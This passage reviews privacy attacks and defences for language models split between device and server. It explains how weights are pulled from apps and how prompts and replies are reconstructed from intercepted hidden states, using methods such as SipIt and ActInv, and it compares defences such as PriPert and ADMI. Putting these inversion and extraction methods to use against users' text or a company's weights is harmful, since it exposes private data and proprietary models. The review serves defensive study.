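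*SLIM*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, concludes that existing schemes are either insecure or slow because they constantly exchange data with the protected area. A phone or computer whose graphics chip had its own protected area wouldn't need to scramble anything. Nvidia has built this into some of its data-centre chips, but *Game of Arrows* describes such hardware as not yet widely available. *TZ-LLM*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, presents a system that protects a language model with TrustZone, the trusted execution environment that phones with Arm processors already have. One of their main problems was fitting the weights into protected memory without slowing the model down.

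### Models in apps

All these designs assume that the company uses a protected area. If an app keeps its model in ordinary storage or memory, the owner doesn't need any of the attacks above. *Game of Arrows* lists three ways to get the weights from a device: unpacking the app's installation file, scanning the memory while the app runs, and monitoring the connection between the processor and the graphics chip. A model that runs in a web browser is just as exposed, because the browser must download the weights to use them.

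Zhang and colleagues checked what 24 Android apps show their users, taking the three most downloaded apps from three app stores for each of eight common tasks. All 24 displayed only the model's final label, not its probabilities. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for testing attackers who see only labels. But an app that doesn't display the probabilities still has to calculate them, and the device's owner can read them from memory unless the app calculates them in a protected area. For apps without that protection, an attacker who sees only labels is weaker than a real one.

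## Recovering the user's text from what the device sends

A split model can also expose the user's text to the company, because the server can try to reconstruct it from the hidden states the device sends. Anyone who intercepts an unencrypted connection can try the same. Most tests assume a server that follows the protocol and keeps what it receives.

### From text embeddings to hidden states

Work on this problem began with small models. Cunningham describes an early attack that partly reconstructed a model's inputs from its intermediate layers but did worse when the model was split at a deeper layer. Other researchers attacked text embeddings, the vectors that search engines use. Some searched for tokens that would produce the observed vector, and others trained a second model to turn vectors back into text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports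 that these attacks had covered models of up to 110 million parameters and texts of up to 422 tokens.

Dong and colleagues showed that a user's prompt can be recovered even from the deep layers of a large model, which many researchers had expected to be safer because the hidden states there are more abstract. They reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100.

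*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states, so in exact arithmetic the layers lose no information about the prompt. Its search method, SipIt, recovers one token at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so an attacker can try tokens until one reproduces that state, then repeat the search at each later position, keeping the recovered tokens fixed. For a 36-token prompt and Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, even trying every token at every position takes only about 5.5 million attempts.

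### Inversion by optimisation

Fan and colleagues' attack, ActInv, searches for all the tokens at once. It lets the input vectors take any value, adjusts them until the client's layers reproduce the intercepted hidden states, and then looks for real tokens.

Take the embedding table from the earlier example, with (2, 0) for "cat", (1, 2) for "dog" and (−1, 1) for "sun", and suppose the device's layers turn (x, y) into (x + y, 2y). The user types "dog", and the server receives (3, 4). The server knows the layers, so it starts from a random row, here "cat", and repeatedly moves its guess in the direction that brings the output closer to (3, 4):

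| Step | Guess | Output of the layers | Squared distance from (3, 4) | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 17 | cat |
| 1 | (2.2, 1.8) | (4, 3.6) | 1.16 | dog |
| 20 | (1.05, 1.99) | (3.04, 3.98) | 0.002 | dog |

The guess only has to end up nearer to "dog" than to any other token, so it doesn't have to reach (1, 2) exactly. This also helps the attack work despite small amounts of noise.

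Fan and colleagues put the first five middle layers on the device and gave the server all the weights. They ran the attack for 2,000 steps per prompt. The table shows the share of the user's tokens that it recovered.

| Model | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Falcon3-1B | 92.3% | 92.1% |
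| Falcon3-10B | 99.1% | 99.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, recovering one prompt took about seven minutes on a single gaming graphics card. At that speed, reading all of a busy service's traffic would be expensive, but an attacker could still target a particular customer.

Moving more layers to the device helps protect the user's text a little. Fan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B while also setting half of the numbers in each hidden state to zero, because the attack was otherwise too successful to show much difference. With two layers on the device, the attack recovered 98.9% of the tokens in general questions and 99.6% in medical questions. With seven layers, a quarter of the model's middle layers, it still recovered 69.8% and 75.8%.

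### Which layers resist inversion

Some layers should be harder to invert than others. Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 0.1. Noise that changes each output by 0.1 then causes an error of 0.05 in the recovered first input and an error of 1, which is 20 times as large, in the second.

Fan and colleagues tried to capture this with a measure they call the perturbation amplification factor:

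PAF = average over random errors of Σᵢ |‖J‖ · cos θᵢ / √(σᵢ + 1)|.

J is the matrix of the layer's slopes, σᵢ are the eigenvalues of J·Jᵀ, and θᵢ is the angle between the i-th eigenvector and the error carried back through the layer. A high PAF is supposed to mean that a layer resists inversion. In Falcon3-1B, PAF ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. Activation functions scored low in all four models tested, and Fan and colleagues concluded that they are weak points for privacy.

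The PAF formula seems to rank some layers backwards. For a layer that multiplies a single number by a, it gives |a|/√(a² + 1), but inverting the layer multiplies an error by 1/|a|. A layer that multiplies by 0.1 therefore gets a PAF of about 0.1, although inverting it makes errors ten times as large. A layer that multiplies by 10 gets a PAF of nearly 1, although inverting it makes errors ten times smaller.

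Fan and colleagues' own check also casts doubt on the conclusion about activation functions. They removed one layer at a time and repeated the attack, expecting the removal of high-PAF layers to help the attacker most. Instead, the correlation between a layer's PAF and the quality of the reconstruction without it was between −0.59 and −0.81. They present this as confirmation, but their prediction implies a positive correlation.

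### Noise and its effect on the answers

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the hidden states or set their smallest numbers to zero. Fan and colleagues' defence, PriPert, also sets numbers to zero, but it uses the slopes of the client's layers to choose them so that the attacker's reconstruction goes as far wrong as possible. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 4 on five criteria. These are the results for Qwen3-0.6B on general questions:

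| Defence | Tokens recovered | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, strength 0.0001 | 98.5% | 3.16 |
| Random noise, strength 0.1 | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Random noise, strength 1 | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| Smallest half set to zero | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| PriPert, 10% set to zero | 79.7% | 3.22 |
| PriPert, 50% set to zero | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 2.4% | 2.34 |

Random noise either leaves most of the text readable or ruins the answers. PriPert does much better, though the average grade hides part of the cost. Between the 10% and 50% settings, the grade for completeness fell from 2.20 to 1.48, while style hardly changed. On Falcon3-1B, the average grade halved, from 2.38 to 1.19, and the attack still recovered 46% of the tokens. (The paper's text gives higher averages for Qwen3-0.6B than its own table, which is the source of the figures here.)

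At a recovery rate of 30%, the reconstructed text can also reveal the prompt's subject. One test prompt asked why some people enjoy being scared by horror movies or roller coasters. With PriPert at 50%, the reconstruction was mostly gibberish but contained "enjoy the sensation", "scared" and "roller coast". A human reader could easily guess the prompt's core intent from these fragments, although Fan and colleagues say the reconstruction failed to capture it.

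The tests probably also make PriPert look more protective than it is. Fan and colleagues' attack adapts to PriPert only partly, though they argue that it does so because its measure of similarity, the cosine, ignores numbers that are zero. If the real hidden state is (1, 2, 2) and the client sends (1, 2, 0), the correct guess has a cosine of about 0.75, while a wrong guess that produces (1, 2, 0) scores 1. An attacker who compared only the positions where the client sent a nonzero number would give the correct guess a 1 as well. Nobody has published results for such an attack on PriPert.

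PriPert raises the device's processing time from about 1 second to 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens. Protecting only names and other sensitive words reduces this to 1.2 seconds, but leaves the rest of each sentence exposed.

Average recovery rates can also make a defence look better or worse than it is. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) tested a defence that blends each hidden state with a secret one from earlier text. The attacker recovered at most 1.5% of 32-token passages without a mistake, but still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and 48% to 66% of the names. The defence also made the model clearly worse at predicting text.

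### Leaks at both ends

When the device also runs the last layers, it doesn't send the reply's text to the server, but the server can run its own copy of those layers on the hidden states it sends back to the device. In the toy model from the first section, applying W to the hidden state (1, 2) shows that C is the most likely token. If the device draws B instead, it has to send B's hidden state to the server to get the token after it, which reveals the choice.

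The attack in *From Prompts to Responses* uses both sources. Gu and colleagues assume that a customer has trained the whole split model further on private data, so the server has only the original versions of the device's layers. The attack first uses the original last layers to estimate the reply, and a small model trained on 50 example texts to estimate the prompt. It then refines both estimates by optimisation, in blocks of 50 tokens because long texts are hard to optimise all at once.

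Gu and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases and is 1 for a perfect copy. With Llama3-8B on questions about company finances, the attack scored 0.87 on prompts and 0.89 on replies. Running the original last layers without optimisation already scored 0.84 on replies.

Putting more layers on the device protected prompts more than replies. These are the scores for Llama3.2-3B, which has 28 middle layers:

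| Middle layers on the device | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 and last 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| First 5 and last 5 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| First 6 and last 6 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

### Retraining the client's layers

These results show that ordinary training doesn't change the device's layers enough to hide the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* measures this directly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. By default, its attacker has the publicly released copy of the device's layers, but in a stronger version of the attack, it has the copy the client has trained. The table shows results for 32-token passages with six layers on the device. The attacker sees gradients only while the client trains the model.

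| Attacker sees | Client's layers known to the attacker | Tokens recovered | Passages recovered without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Public copy | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Hidden states | Trained copy | 94.8% | 20.2% |
| Hidden states and gradients | Public copy | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| Hidden states and gradients | Trained copy | 98.3% | 58.6% |

Keeping the trained layers secret reduced token recovery by less than one percentage point. The effect on perfect recovery of whole passages is larger because a single wrong token makes a passage imperfect. If mistakes were independent, 94.2% token accuracy would mean recovering about 15% of 32-token passages perfectly (0.942³²).

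Gu and colleagues therefore propose training the device's layers to differ from the public version. Their defence, ADMI, trains the last layers to give different results from the original ones when both receive the same hidden states. It also adds a noisy bottleneck after the first layers, trained to pass on as little information about the prompt as possible. An adapter on the device carries some of the lost information from the first layers to the last without sending it to the server.

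The next table gives the highest score that any of three attacks achieved in three of the nine combinations of model and data.

| Model and data | Prompt, no defence | Reply, no defence | Prompt, ADMI | Reply, ADMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, finance | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B, medicine | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

ADMI protected prompts well in all nine combinations, but in the last row it barely protected replies. The paper's main comparison gives only 0.49 for those replies because it reports the two-ended attack. Simply running the original last layers scored 0.76, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works better.

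Answer quality usually fell only slightly. On finance questions, Llama3-8B's score for agreement with the correct answer fell from 0.527 to 0.515, but Llama3.2-3B's score on general questions fell further, from 0.220 to 0.155. The models also generated text 18% to 25% more slowly and took 27% to 57% longer to train.

All three attacks assume that the device's layers still resemble the public ones, so ADMI's protection depends on keeping the new layers secret. The tests don't include a server that obtains those layers, or one that trains a new inverter on hidden states whose text it knows. A server could learn some of the text if, for example, a customer later published it.

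### Privacy for the user or secrecy for the company

An attacker who doesn't know the client's layers does worse, but may still recover a lot. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) assume the attacker knows only the parts of the model it runs. Their attack scored 43% in Fan and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B, while ActInv, which uses knowledge of the client's layers, scored more than 99%. Dong and colleagues' version for unknown weights trains a translation model on hidden states from the attacker's own texts. It reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

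Secret layers would therefore help the user, but the main potential attackers would still have access to them. The company built the layers, and every customer's device holds a copy. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) says that distributed systems mostly use open models because deploying a secret one would reveal its weights to every participating client.

A trusted execution environment on the device wouldn't protect the user's text. SipIt's token-by-token search needs only the outputs of the layers, so another customer could run candidate texts through an identical device and compare the results with intercepted traffic. Encrypting the outputs would stop that customer, but the server's operator could still recover the text, because the server has to decrypt the outputs and the operator already has the layers.

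The user's and the company's interests also conflict over how to split the model. With six layers at each end, every user would hold 12 of Llama3.2-3B's 28 middle layers, and the attack would still recover much of the text. Retraining helps the user more, but it requires giving them weights they can read and change, and gradients that have passed through the company's secret layers, which could help someone copy the model. A company that refuses to share more layers or allow retraining can keep more of its model secret, but it can also still read its users' text.

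### What each protection covers

Encrypting the connection stops an eavesdropper but not the server. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, make this point about a scheme in which the client rotates its hidden states with a secret key and the server uses the same key to rotate them back. An attack on the captured traffic scored only 3.7%, but the server has the original hidden states in its memory. A version that kept changing the key reduced throughput by 63%, and the server still had access to those states.

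The main options differ in whom they protect against and in what they require from the company:

| Protection | Does it hide the text from the server? | Effect on the company's secrets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | No | None | Very little |
| Noise or zeroed numbers | Partly | Customers still hold the first layers | Worse answers |
| Retrained client layers | Mostly, while the new layers stay secret | Customers need changeable layers and gradients | Extra training and slower replies |
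| Computing on encrypted data | Yes | Weights can stay on the server | Very slow |
| Attested server hardware | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Weights can stay on the server | Special chips and trust in their maker |

Computing on encrypted data gives the strongest protection in principle, because the server never sees the hidden states. But it is slow even for small models. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) cites a 2023 paper that, according to its title, performs secure inference of LLaMA-7B "in five minutes", while the model normally needs a fraction of a second per token. Fan and colleagues consider such methods impractical for phones and similar devices. The protocol would also have to withstand dishonest clients.

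Attested hardware moves the protected area from the user's device to the server. The server's chip sends the device a signed statement of which program it is running. The device checks the statement and then encrypts the text so that only that program can read it. The company's staff can't see the text, and the customer never receives any weights. This removes the conflict between the user's privacy and the secrecy of the weights, which is the main reason for splitting the model. The company could also have the program detect attempts to copy the model, as long as users accept what the detector reports. But users have to trust the chip's maker and whoever checked the program, and a flaw in the chip could expose both the text and the weights.
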